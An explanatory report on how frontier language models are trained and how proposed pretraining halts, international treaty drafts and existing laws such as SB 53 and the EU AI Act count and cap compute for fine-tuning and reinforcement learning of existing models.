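# Fine-tuning existing frontier AI models during a halt on pretraining

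## How a general model is trained, and what a pretraining halt leaves open

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one short piece at a time. Its behaviour comes from its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers set during training through repeated small corrections. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek train these models in stages. In the first and usually the largest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing and code. Later stages, together called post-training, train the model to answer questions and carry out tasks. The same model can then draft letters, write software and discuss a diagnosis, and its developer can train it further for any of these jobs.

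A pretraining halt is a rule or promise not to start new pretraining runs, or not to start any above a stated size. Its advocates want to hold back the growth of AI capability until researchers can better understand and control the systems. Existing models would stay in use, and under many wordings of the halt their owners could keep training them. How much their capabilities could still grow depends on what the later stages of training do to a model and which training the halt covers.

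### From random numbers to a released model

DeepSeek-V3, a general model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives figures for the main stages of its training. The model is well behind today's best systems.

Pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens of text and code, mostly in English and Chinese. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and V3's vocabulary holds about 128,000 of them. The weights started as random numbers. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, calculates which small change to each weight would have made that token more likely, and shifts all the weights a little in those directions. For most of the run, V3 processed about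 63 million tokens between shifts, so pretraining took well over 200,000 shifts. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently and holds a great deal of knowledge but may answer a question with a list of further questions, because some texts continue that way.

Continued pretraining uses the same next-token procedure but starts from the weights of an existing model, and it still produces a base model. The new material might be medical journals or a large collection of code. DeepSeek used this stage to increase the length of text V3 could handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then to 128,000, in two phases of 1,000 steps each. The step size was the same as at the very end of pretraining, a thirtieth of its peak, so the changes to the weights were small.

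In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. DeepSeek assembled 1.5 million of them, each pairing a request with a good response, and training adjusted the weights to make similar responses more probable. Models generated some of the examples. For mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles, DeepSeek used an internal version of DeepSeek-R1, its model for long step-by-step reasoning. The company also trained expert models for single domains, had them generate many answers, and kept the good ones as examples for V3. After this stage, a model behaves like an assistant.

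Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way of scoring answers, but no worked solutions. The model generates several complete attempts at a task, called rollouts. A second model or a simple program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. When a program can verify the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model can find methods this way that nobody demonstrated, though it has to succeed occasionally for training to have anything to reinforce.

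A model's weights stop changing at release, and answering users' questions doesn't alter them. The developer can resume training from those weights at any later date. DeepSeek also published V3's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can resume training that model.

Scores before and after post-training roughly show what the later stages add. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, DeepSeek-V3's base model scored 87.1% and the finished model 88.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, the score rose from 64.4% to 75.9%. DeepSeek tested the two models in different ways, so part of the difference may come from the test format.

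### How large a training run is

The usual measure of a training run is the amount of arithmetic in it. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To predict one token, the computer multiplies once by each weight and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations per weight. Calculating how each weight should change takes about four more.

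When a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the formula for training compute counts only those active parameters. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but most of its layers divide most of their weights into 256 blocks called experts, and send each token through only eight of these plus one block that all tokens share. As a result, V3 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, and its training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give an answer about eighteen times too high.

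The rule is only approximate. V3's training on longer texts covered about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total, but took 119,000 chip-hours, more than 4% of the 2,664,000 used for pretraining. This is partly because a model relates each token to the ones before it, which takes more work as the text gets longer, and the formula doesn't include that work.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took 5,000 chip hours, about 0.2% of V3's training. That figure leaves out earlier research, and it does not appear to include the training of the R1 model that generated many of the examples. A small post-training stage was normal at the time. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that most language models had until recently received 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training.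 This began to change around September 2024, as developers found ways to make good use of far more compute in reinforcement learning. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and keep the same performance. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less total training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, and it did better on many useful tasks. If the tenfold estimate is roughly right, a rule that ignores post-training would miss a large source of improvement in models.

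### Measuring what comes out

Compute measures what a developer puts into a model. To see what the training achieved, one can begin with the quantity that pretraining itself drives down, the log-perplexity. It is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text that it did not train on:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is one half, 2.30 when p is one tenth, and 0 when p is 1, so lower is better. It is also called cross-entropy loss, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* confirms that OpenAI tracks it on text held out of training.

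In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He put GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is customary, the typical probability that the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then past 45%. These gains look small, but Pachocki associates GPT-3.5's figure with fluent conversation, GPT-4's with productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning (working a problem out in writing before answering it), and the recent models' with "transformative capabilities" in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics. He adds that nobody could have predicted those abilities from the numbers.

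Log-perplexity can miss capability gained through further training of existing models. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki himself listed drawbacks of the metric, including that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises a model's capability without lowering its perplexity at all. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the metric covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture". He adds that scores are hard to compare between companies because developers cut text into tokens differently and train on different data.

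The Epoch Capabilities Index measures a finished model by combining its results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one number. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, at 136.6 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Its estimate for o1 is 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, so a one-point gap between two models may not reflect a real difference in capability.

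METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives models tasks for which it knows or estimates how long a skilled person needs. It then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however fast the model itself works. The tasks come mainly from software and related technical work, so a model that trained only on medical cases and then showed a longer horizon would have improved outside medicine, which researchers call transfer.

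### Three forms of halt and one hospital

The simplest halt forbids starting any new pretraining run. In a temporary and voluntary case, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining from November 2026 to January, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Other proposals set a limit in FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one such treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP, so the upper limit is a little below the compute already used to train existing models.

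A halt can also limit the resulting model, barring any model from passing a certain log-perplexity or score on capability tests, however much compute went into it. Pachocki's proposal is an example. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he asked developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

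Suppose a hospital takes the published weights of DeepSeek-V3 and fine-tunes them on 200,000 past cases, each with the findings, the diagnosis and the treatment. At 2,000 tokens a case and three passes, it would train on 1.2 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, the training takes 6 × 37 billion × 1.2 billion, or about 2.7×10^20 FLOP, which is one 12,000th of V3's pretraining compute. DeepSeek needed 180,000 chip hours for each trillion tokens and assumed a price of $2 an hour. At that rate the hospital would pay about $430. A hospital would not match DeepSeek's efficiency, but even many times that amount would be small.

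A ban on new pretraining runs would still allow a hospital to fine-tune a finished model on worked examples. It is less clear whether the hospital could first train the model on a few billion tokens of medical journals. This training uses next-token prediction, the same procedure as pretraining, so unless the ban defines its terms, people could disagree about whether the step counts as a new pretraining run.

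Whether a FLOP limit allows the hospital's fine-tuning depends on where the count starts. If only the new operations count, the total is 2.7×10^20, far below even the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. If the model's original pretraining also counts, the total is 3.3×10^24, which is over the prohibited level before fine-tuning begins. Scher and colleagues deal with further training through a separate post-training cap, and they want explicit exceptions for safe, application-specific AI such as self-driving cars. A medical version of a general model might not qualify for such an exception, because it can still write code.

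A limit on log-perplexity would hardly affect the hospital. Training on case histories does little to improve a model's prediction of general text and may make it slightly worse, so a model within the limit would most likely stay there. A limit on capability is harder to apply, because nobody can say beforehand whether the hospital will break it. If the model starts just under the permitted score and its medical training also improves its reasoning in other fields, the finished model will exceed the limit. If the gains stay within medicine, its score on a broad index would barely change. Someone has to test the model after training to find out, when the weights already exist.

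The hospital's $430 of training is therefore lawful under one rule and forbidden under another. Under a third, its legality depends on how well the training works. Anyone drafting a halt still has to settle whether this kind of training raises a model's general capability and whether the rules count it.

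## What proposed halt agreements say about post-training

Researchers and campaign groups have published several designs for an international halt on AI development. All the designs that include numbers limit training compute. Of those discussed here, only the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 sets a separate cap on further training of existing models.

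### MIRI's draft treaty

The United States and China would lead the coalition behind the treaty and be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would maintain the detailed rules and oversee training runs. The treaty aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the authors define as AI so far beyond human cognitive ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the authors restrict training well before the point where they expect danger.

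Article II defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, and post-training as any training run after pretraining. Under the proposal, all training of a model created before the agreement took effect also counts as post-training, so a hospital that trains DeepSeek-V3 on medical journals would be post-training the model.

Article IV bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, in addition to the general ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP. Before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report it, hand over the training code and a FLOP estimate, and give the technical body's staff supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and either can demand changes. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour.

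These limits are high by the standards of 2024. DeepSeek-V3's small post-training stage took roughly 6×10^21 FLOP, assuming the chips ran as fast as in pretraining, so DeepSeek could have done all of it without approval. The cap of 10^23 FLOP would allow about 450 billion tokens of further training on a model like V3, or 3% of the number used in its pretraining. The hospital that fine-tuned V3 on 200,000 past cases would use less than 1/300 of the cap.

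The cap applies to a single run, and neither article has a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. On a literal reading, a developer could do run after run of 9×10^22 FLOP as long as the inspectors approved each one. The inspectors could refuse once they saw where the series was heading, but the draft leaves that to their judgement.

### Why post-training has its own cap

Scher and colleagues added the separate cap because of the models already in circulation. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they expect developers to have published the weights of many of them by the time a treaty takes effect. No treaty could realistically stop people who have downloaded a model from copying and running it. Large training runs are easier to stop because they need many chips for a long time, and the treaty would move all but small clusters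 of AI chips into monitored facilities. The proposal therefore lets people keep using the older models, including those far above the new limit, and bans only large modifications to them.

Without the second cap, the general limit would have allowed up to 10^24 FLOP of further training in a single run on any of these models, ten times as much as the second cap allows. These models are already among the most capable in the world.

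The authors don't derive the 10^23 FLOP cap on post-training, though they give reasons for the other two thresholds. The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is about a week's work for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which is more than a hobbyist would use by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. For the higher threshold, 10^24 FLOP, the authors think AI trained with less than that on current algorithms is unlikely to be dangerous, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improve. The post-training cap is ten times the lower threshold and a tenth of the higher one, and they may have picked it because it is the midpoint.

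MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so a run at the post-training cap would cost about $100,000. That run would take 73 days at full speed on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the treaty allows outside monitored facilities. MIRI describes its numbers as a best guess that negotiators can change. It lists the many uncertainties in how post-training compute affects a model's performance as a weakness of FLOP limits. Researchers understand the effect of pretraining compute somewhat better.

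This uncertainty affects the post-training cap most. MIRI recommends keeping AI below today's frontier as a precaution, and the limit of 10^24 FLOP should do that for newly trained models, at least until algorithms improve. But post-training can start from the best existing model, and if a developer spends 10^23 FLOP on that model and the training works, the result is beyond the frontier. The strongest new models during such a halt would probably come from permitted post-training, and the cap would largely determine how fast they improved.

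The treaty lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. If early runs showed that 10^23 FLOP produced large gains in general capability, the technical body could lower the cap, but the models from those runs would already exist.

MIRI's limits are very low by the standards of current law. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on MIRI's post about the thresholds pointed out that the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general models with systemic risk. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning. These laws regulate developers above their thresholds, whereas Scher and colleagues would ban the training outright, at a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. The commenter warned that policymakers might dismiss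 the proposal as out of touch, but was sympathetic to it and suspected that legislators had picked their numbers for political feasibility.

The authors answered that they had focused largely on the safety analysis, and that they hoped it would be useful to current regulators too. They argue for a low limit because nobody knows how many FLOP would produce superintelligence, and they compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where it is sensible to brake hard. They also expect a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, by which time 10^24 FLOP will be enough to train a more capable model than it is now. These are good reasons to set the limit well below the frontier, but they don't favour 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25, and they don't resolve the worry that governments will refuse to start so low.

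Another commenter thought that limits should depend on what inspectors can enforce. If someone could build superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, which takes about 27 hours on one H100, no compute limit would stop them, and a sensible plan shouldn't rely on one.

### How other proposals treat existing models

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four concentrate on verification methods and leave the thresholds open. The other four state thresholds, but only Scher and colleagues set a strict cap on post-training.

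*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "pause button" that would prevent large training runs by controlling chips. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, an online essay published by the Future of Life Institute in 2025, proposes limits on both the compute that goes into a model and the speed at which it runs. The limits are in Chapter 8 and the counting rules are in the appendixes. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) proposes a licensing system. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) has a shorter proposal.

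| Proposal | Ban on training above | Approval, registration or monitoring above | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Separate cap of 10^23 FLOP per run |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | No figure | Part of the total under one proposed counting method |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Part of the model's total |
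| Miotti and co-authors | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence if it increases capability |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP, unless developers can guarantee safety | A set model size, for example 1 billion parameters | No rule |

### A large medical training run

Suppose a company has a general model from before the halt and wants to spend 5×10^23 FLOP training it for medical work. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, that is about 2.3 trillion tokens, or 15% as many as it was pretrained on. At the speed and price assumed in the hospital example, the run would cost about $800,000. The company would probably be continuing pretraining on a huge body of medical text, or using reinforcement learning on a large set of medical tasks, because one hospital's records would be far too few for a run of this size.

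Under MIRI's draft, the run is five times over the post-training cap, so the company would need an exception. Article IV lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe, but the Executive Council can veto them. Some exceptions would permit supervised runs above 10^24 FLOP, and others would give runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP a presumption of approval.

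The clause doesn't mention the post-training cap, so the company's position is unclear. Its lawyers could argue that the run counts as a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and so qualifies for the presumption of approval. An inspector could reply that the presumption applies only to runs that need permission, and that Article IV bans this one. It would also be strange if the technical body could exempt a run above 10^24 FLOP but not a smaller one. The drafters may have overlooked the case.

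The company would also have to show that its model is medical technology. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 refers to specialised training for "narrow safety or medical purposes", which hardly describes a general model. The companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets out yet another procedure. Its *Article IV* requires two thirds of the Executive Council to vote for an exception. The monitoring agency has 30 days to respond to a report of a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If it neither responds nor asks for more time, the developer has approval. This version has the same gap on post-training.

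Aguirre would almost certainly allow the run. In the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, he counts a fine-tuned model's compute as the original model's total plus any compute used for fine-tuning and preparing the data. For DeepSeek-V3, the new total would be about 3.8×10^24 FLOP, below even the 10^25 threshold for registration. His cap is 2,000 times the size of the medical run, so the run would push a model over the cap only if the model were already within 0.05% of it.

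A cap on total compute eventually stops a developer who keeps fine-tuning the same model, because each run adds to the total. The company could repeat its medical run on DeepSeek-V3, an older model, almost 2,000 times before reaching 10^27 FLOP. It would reach the cap much sooner if it used a larger AI model to write the training examples, because Aguirre would also count the compute behind that model.

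Aguirre adds rules based on what a system can do. A model strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence would need registration before training, and one strong in all three would need a regulator to approve its safety plan. For a general model, he defines strong intelligence as matching human experts across a broad range of tasks. So a general model that was only competent before its medical training might stay outside these rules if it became an expert only in medicine, but come under them if it improved in many fields.

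The proposal of Al Ramiah and colleagues is harder to apply. They give 10^25 FLOP as an example of a ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny" when a developer crossed it, while Koopmanschap and Barten list the same number as a strict limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues probably intend a ban, because Koopmanschap worked on both papers and the pause button is meant to prevent runs beyond a critical threshold.

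Their discussion of thresholds contains no rule for fine-tuning, but one mechanism they describe would cover it. Secure processors would issue receipts for the computation behind a set of weights. An inspector could follow the receipts back to the random weights at the start of pretraining and add up all the computation that went into the finished model. By this count, a DeepSeek-V3 fine-tuned for medicine would stay under 10^25 FLOP, and the company could go ahead. If the company started from a model that had already passed 10^25 FLOP, any further training would be a violation, or at least a reason for scrutiny.

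Miotti and co-authors propose regulating further training by its effect on the model. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a modification that increases a model's capability would require an application licence, however little compute it took. ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti founded, describes a similar system in policy briefs. One sets the same 10^25 FLOP threshold for a training licence. Another proposes automatic approval for applications that closely resemble an existing licence and involve "no significant capability upgrades". A medical product would still need approval from the medical regulator.

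A company has little reason to do an expensive medical training run unless it improves the model, so it should expect a proper review. It is hard to decide what counts as a significant upgrade. A regulator who looked at overall ability might not review a model that had improved only at diagnosis, but one who looked at each skill separately would. Unlike a FLOP limit, this approach can catch a run that uses little compute but makes a model much more capable. Like any rule based on capability, though, it leaves the company unsure before training whether the model will need a review.

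PauseAI would allow training of general systems "more powerful than GPT-4" only if developers could guarantee their safety. A model falls into this category if it has more than 10^12 parameters, used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The proposal doesn't mention fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3 would stay under the parameter and compute limits even after the medical run, but it might well exceed the capability limit. A newer and larger model could exceed all three limits before the company began fine-tuning it. A strict reading of the proposal would then prohibit any further training of that model without a safety guarantee. The proposal could also be read as applying only to new models, in which case the company could continue.

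PauseAI says it isn't targeting narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. This exemption would cover a program that only reads scans, but it is very unlikely to cover a general model with extra medical training.

### Research on better training methods

A compute cap holds back progress only if developers can't get more out of each FLOP. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI development to continue even under a training compute limit below what developers commonly use, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If post-training methods improved at the same rate, after two years a run at the 10^23 FLOP cap would achieve what now takes 9×10^23 FLOP.

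For this reason, Article VIII of MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training. It covers new methods for training general-purpose AI, explicitly including advances in post-training, if they would significantly increase capabilities or greatly reduce the compute required. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. MIRI is particularly worried about a discovery that makes much better use of fine-tuning, because it could come with little warning, whereas steady improvement would give governments time to respond.

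Under the treaty, research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis and drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general cognitive capabilities. Medical researchers may not know at the start of a project whether it will meet this condition, because a more efficient way to train a model on diagnoses may also work for law or programming. They could apply existing methods to new medical data, but inventing a better method could make their project restricted research.

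PauseAI is more tentative. It thinks governments should consider limiting the publication of new training algorithms and of techniques for running models, since some of these could greatly change what people can do with existing models. MIRI's list of restricted training methods leaves out techniques such as better prompting, which don't change a model's parameters, but MIRI does want to restrict research that advances the algorithms used to run models.

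Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would both lower the compute limit as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. Aguirre relies mainly on an adjustable cap, but he would also forbid some kinds of development that he considers intrinsically dangerous, such as AI that can improve itself autonomously.

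A lower limit works well for new models but is hard to apply to existing ones, whose developers have already used the compute. Aguirre's limit applies to all the computation behind a model's output, so lowering it could make it illegal to run an existing model, let alone fine-tune it. Regulators would have to exempt such models or withdraw them from use, and they couldn't retrieve weights that people had already downloaded. A separate post-training cap avoids this problem because regulators can lower it without changing the legal status of models people already use.

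## Counting and checking post-training compute

A cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training works only if developers and inspectors agree on which operations count. For supervised fine-tuning and continued pretraining, they can use the rule of thumb for pretraining, 6 × parameters × tokens. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model has to generate text before being trained on it.

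### The cost of a rollout

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it afterwards takes the usual 6. If the developer trains on every token exactly once, the total is:

reinforcement learning FLOP ≈ 8 × active parameters × rollout tokens

The same formula appears in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of small language models that learn chess, and in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026). Both papers count the tokens in the task as well as the answer, because the model has to process all of them, so a 7,000-token patient record with a 3,000-token answer counts as 10,000 tokens.

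Many training runs use more compute than this. Developers often keep a frozen copy of the original model and penalise the new one for drifting too far from it. The copy must also process every rollout, which raises the figure from 8 to 10 FLOP per parameter per token. If a second model grades the answers, it adds 2 FLOP per token for each of its own parameters, whereas a program that checks arithmetic adds almost nothing.

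The difference can be large. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), Wilhelm and Kao trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The best runs used about 72% of their FLOP for updating the weights when simple rules scored the answers, and about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter model scored them. The rule of thumb predicts 75% and 47%. The match is partly luck, because Wilhelm and Kao trained only a small set of added weights, which changes how much compute an update takes.

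Developers also throw rollouts away. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each attempt at a task with the average of a group of attempts. Often all the attempts succeed or all fail, which leaves no difference to learn from. *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of how to predict whether an attempt will succeed, ran DeepSeek-V3.2 50 times on each of 214 simulated medical consultations. The model questioned a patient played by another model, could order tests, and then gave a diagnosis. In 102 of the cases, all 50 attempts had the same outcome. A developer who dropped those cases would generate every rollout but train on only about half, using nearly 10 FLOP per parameter for each token trained on. With fewer attempts per case, even more cases would have the same outcome every time.

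Some developers do the reverse and train on a stored rollout several times, as in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026). Each extra pass adds 6 FLOP per parameter but avoids generating new text. Two developers could therefore report the same number of rollouts but have used very different amounts of compute.

### What 10^23 FLOP buys

The table shows how many tokens a developer could train on under the draft treaty's cap, for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and for a larger one.

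| Type of training | FLOP per active parameter, per token trained on | 37 billion active parameters | 200 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | 6 | 450 billion tokens | 83 billion tokens |
| Reinforcement learning, every token used once | 8 | 340 billion | 63 billion |
| Reinforcement learning, half the rollouts thrown away | 10 | 270 billion | 50 billion |
| Reinforcement learning, nine tenths thrown away | 26 | 100 billion | 19 billion |

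For the smaller model, 340 billion tokens is 34 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each. That is a lot by academic standards, since a training experiment in *Divergent Paths* used 16,000 rollouts. The token and rollout counts for the smaller model are slightly too high when rollouts are long, because the formula undercounts the compute that long texts require.

A fixed compute cap restricts larger models more. A model with 200 billion active parameters gets 6.3 million rollouts from a budget that gives the smaller model 34 million. Wilhelm and Kao also point out that a larger model gets fewer rollouts and fewer updates from a fixed number of FLOP.

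This might suit the drafters of a halt, since the largest models are often the most capable and the ones they most want to keep from improving. But a larger model may also learn more from each rollout, so it could get more than a fifth of the improvement from a fifth as many rollouts.

### What belongs in the count

MIRI admits that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities, but its draft treaty settles how to count operations on numbers of different sizes. Developers would report either the total number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so using 8-bit numbers would not lower the reported count. The harder disputes are over which computations count as part of a training run.

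Researchers disagree on how to count the compute used to generate rollouts. The FLOP total in *Planner-R1* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for small models that plan and use tools, covers only the weight updates, because the training software did not report the rest. *Neural Thickets* (2026) gives a figure of 8 FLOP per parameter for a common method. That includes 2 for processing the rollout, 2 for the frozen copy of the model and 4 for calculating the changes to the weights, with no separate entry for generation.

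The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues lists reinforcement learning among its examples of training runs. Reinforcement learning needs rollouts, so the natural reading is that the compute used to generate them counts towards the cap. Leaving it out could greatly understate a run's compute. For example, if only the weight updates counted and a developer kept one rollout in ten for training, a run officially at the cap would really have used 4.3×10^23 FLOP.

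**Synthetic data.** Developers also use models to write training examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model may need several attempts to produce an acceptable example, and every attempt uses compute. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives the total as 2 × attempts × parameters × tokens. The hospital that fine-tuned V3 on 200,000 cases used 2.7×10^20 FLOP for training. If V3 had written those cases itself, at four attempts each, the writing would have added about 1.2×10^20 FLOP. A model with 200 billion active parameters would have added 6.4×10^20 FLOP, more than twice the compute used for training.

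Generating synthetic examples doesn't change any parameters, so on a strict reading of the draft treaty it isn't part of a training run. This treats synthetic examples differently from rollouts, even though a successful rollout and a good synthetic example can be the same text by the same model. Aguirre's rule avoids this inconsistency by including the compute used to prepare the data. It makes sense to count the compute for text that a developer generates for a particular run, but nobody could count it for all the machine-written text already on the internet.

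**Distillation** is training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek did this when it used R1's answers to fine-tune V3. One could count only the FLOP that the stronger model uses to write the answers, which is easy to measure but is a poor measure of how much skill the answers pass on. One could also count the FLOP used to train the stronger model. Training R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP, so anyone who trained a model on even a few thousand of its answers would reach about forty times the cap.

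A halt on new capabilities probably doesn't need the stricter method, because distillation mostly spreads abilities that some existing model already has. The exception is when the stronger model has improved during the halt. A workable compromise might be to count the compute used to write the answers, plus any post-training the stronger model has received since the halt began. This would also cover a developer who trains separate models for medicine, law and programming and then trains a single general model on their answers.

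A fine-tuning run can fail by crashing or by leaving the model worse than before. Suppose a run crashes at 9×10^22 FLOP and the developer starts again from the original weights. When the new run reaches the same point, the developer has used 1.8×10^23 FLOP, but only half of that contributed to the current weights.

The draft treaty has no rule for crashes. It does count large-scale hyperparameter searches, in which a developer tries many settings, such as different step sizes, and keeps the best result. Twenty trials of 10^22 FLOP would add up to twice the cap, even though the chosen model received only a twentieth of the total. That seems too strict if the aim is to limit what goes into a model. But inspectors can measure how much computation the chips did much more easily than they can decide which of it was useful. Counting everything and making an allowance for documented failures would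 be simpler than arguing about each crash.

The draft treaty has no rule for adding up successive fine-tuning runs on the same model, which may be its most important omission. Ten approved runs of 9×10^22 FLOP each come to 9×10^23 FLOP. For a model the size of V3, that is enough for 3 trillion rollout tokens, a fifth of the number used to pretrain V3.

A cumulative cap would add the runs together, but a hundred hospitals fine-tuning their own copies of V3 shouldn't use up one another's allowance. The count for each copy would therefore have to include every run between the weights at the start of the halt and that copy's current weights. If a developer combined two fine-tuned copies into one model, the runs behind both would count.

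Under such a cap, ordinary maintenance would eventually become illegal. A company that updates its model every month with 10^22 FLOP of training would use up the allowance in ten months, and would then have to freeze the model, go back to an earlier version or ask for an exception. Developers would also need reliable training records for any weights they obtained from someone else. These are drawbacks, but without cumulative counting the cap would limit only the size of each update, not how much a model could change over many updates.

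### How California and the European Union count

Existing laws count compute cumulatively, but they use the total to decide which developers have to report on their models and manage the risks, not to ban training.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative. A model pretrained with 9.5×10^25 operations would therefore come under the law after about 5×10^24 more, even if the developer split them across many runs.

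That settles the question of successive fine-tunes. It is less clear whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts, or whether "reinforcement learning" includes rollouts that the developer threw away. Under SB 53, these questions matter only for models close to the threshold. MIRI's post-training cap is a thousandth of that threshold, so an amount of compute that is negligible under SB 53 could seriously violate the treaty.

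The European Union's AI Act also relies on cumulative training compute. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on who has to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video. The Commission had suggested 10^22 in a working paper earlier that year, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two documents. With the final threshold, a company under MIRI's cap could use as much compute on one post-training run as the Commission considers enough to train a whole general-purpose model.

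The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model, with a provider's obligations, if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, or 33 times MIRI's cap. For DeepSeek-V3, it is about 1.1×10^24. The 5×10^23 FLOP medical training run in the earlier example would break MIRI's cap but fall well below either threshold, so the company would not become a new provider.

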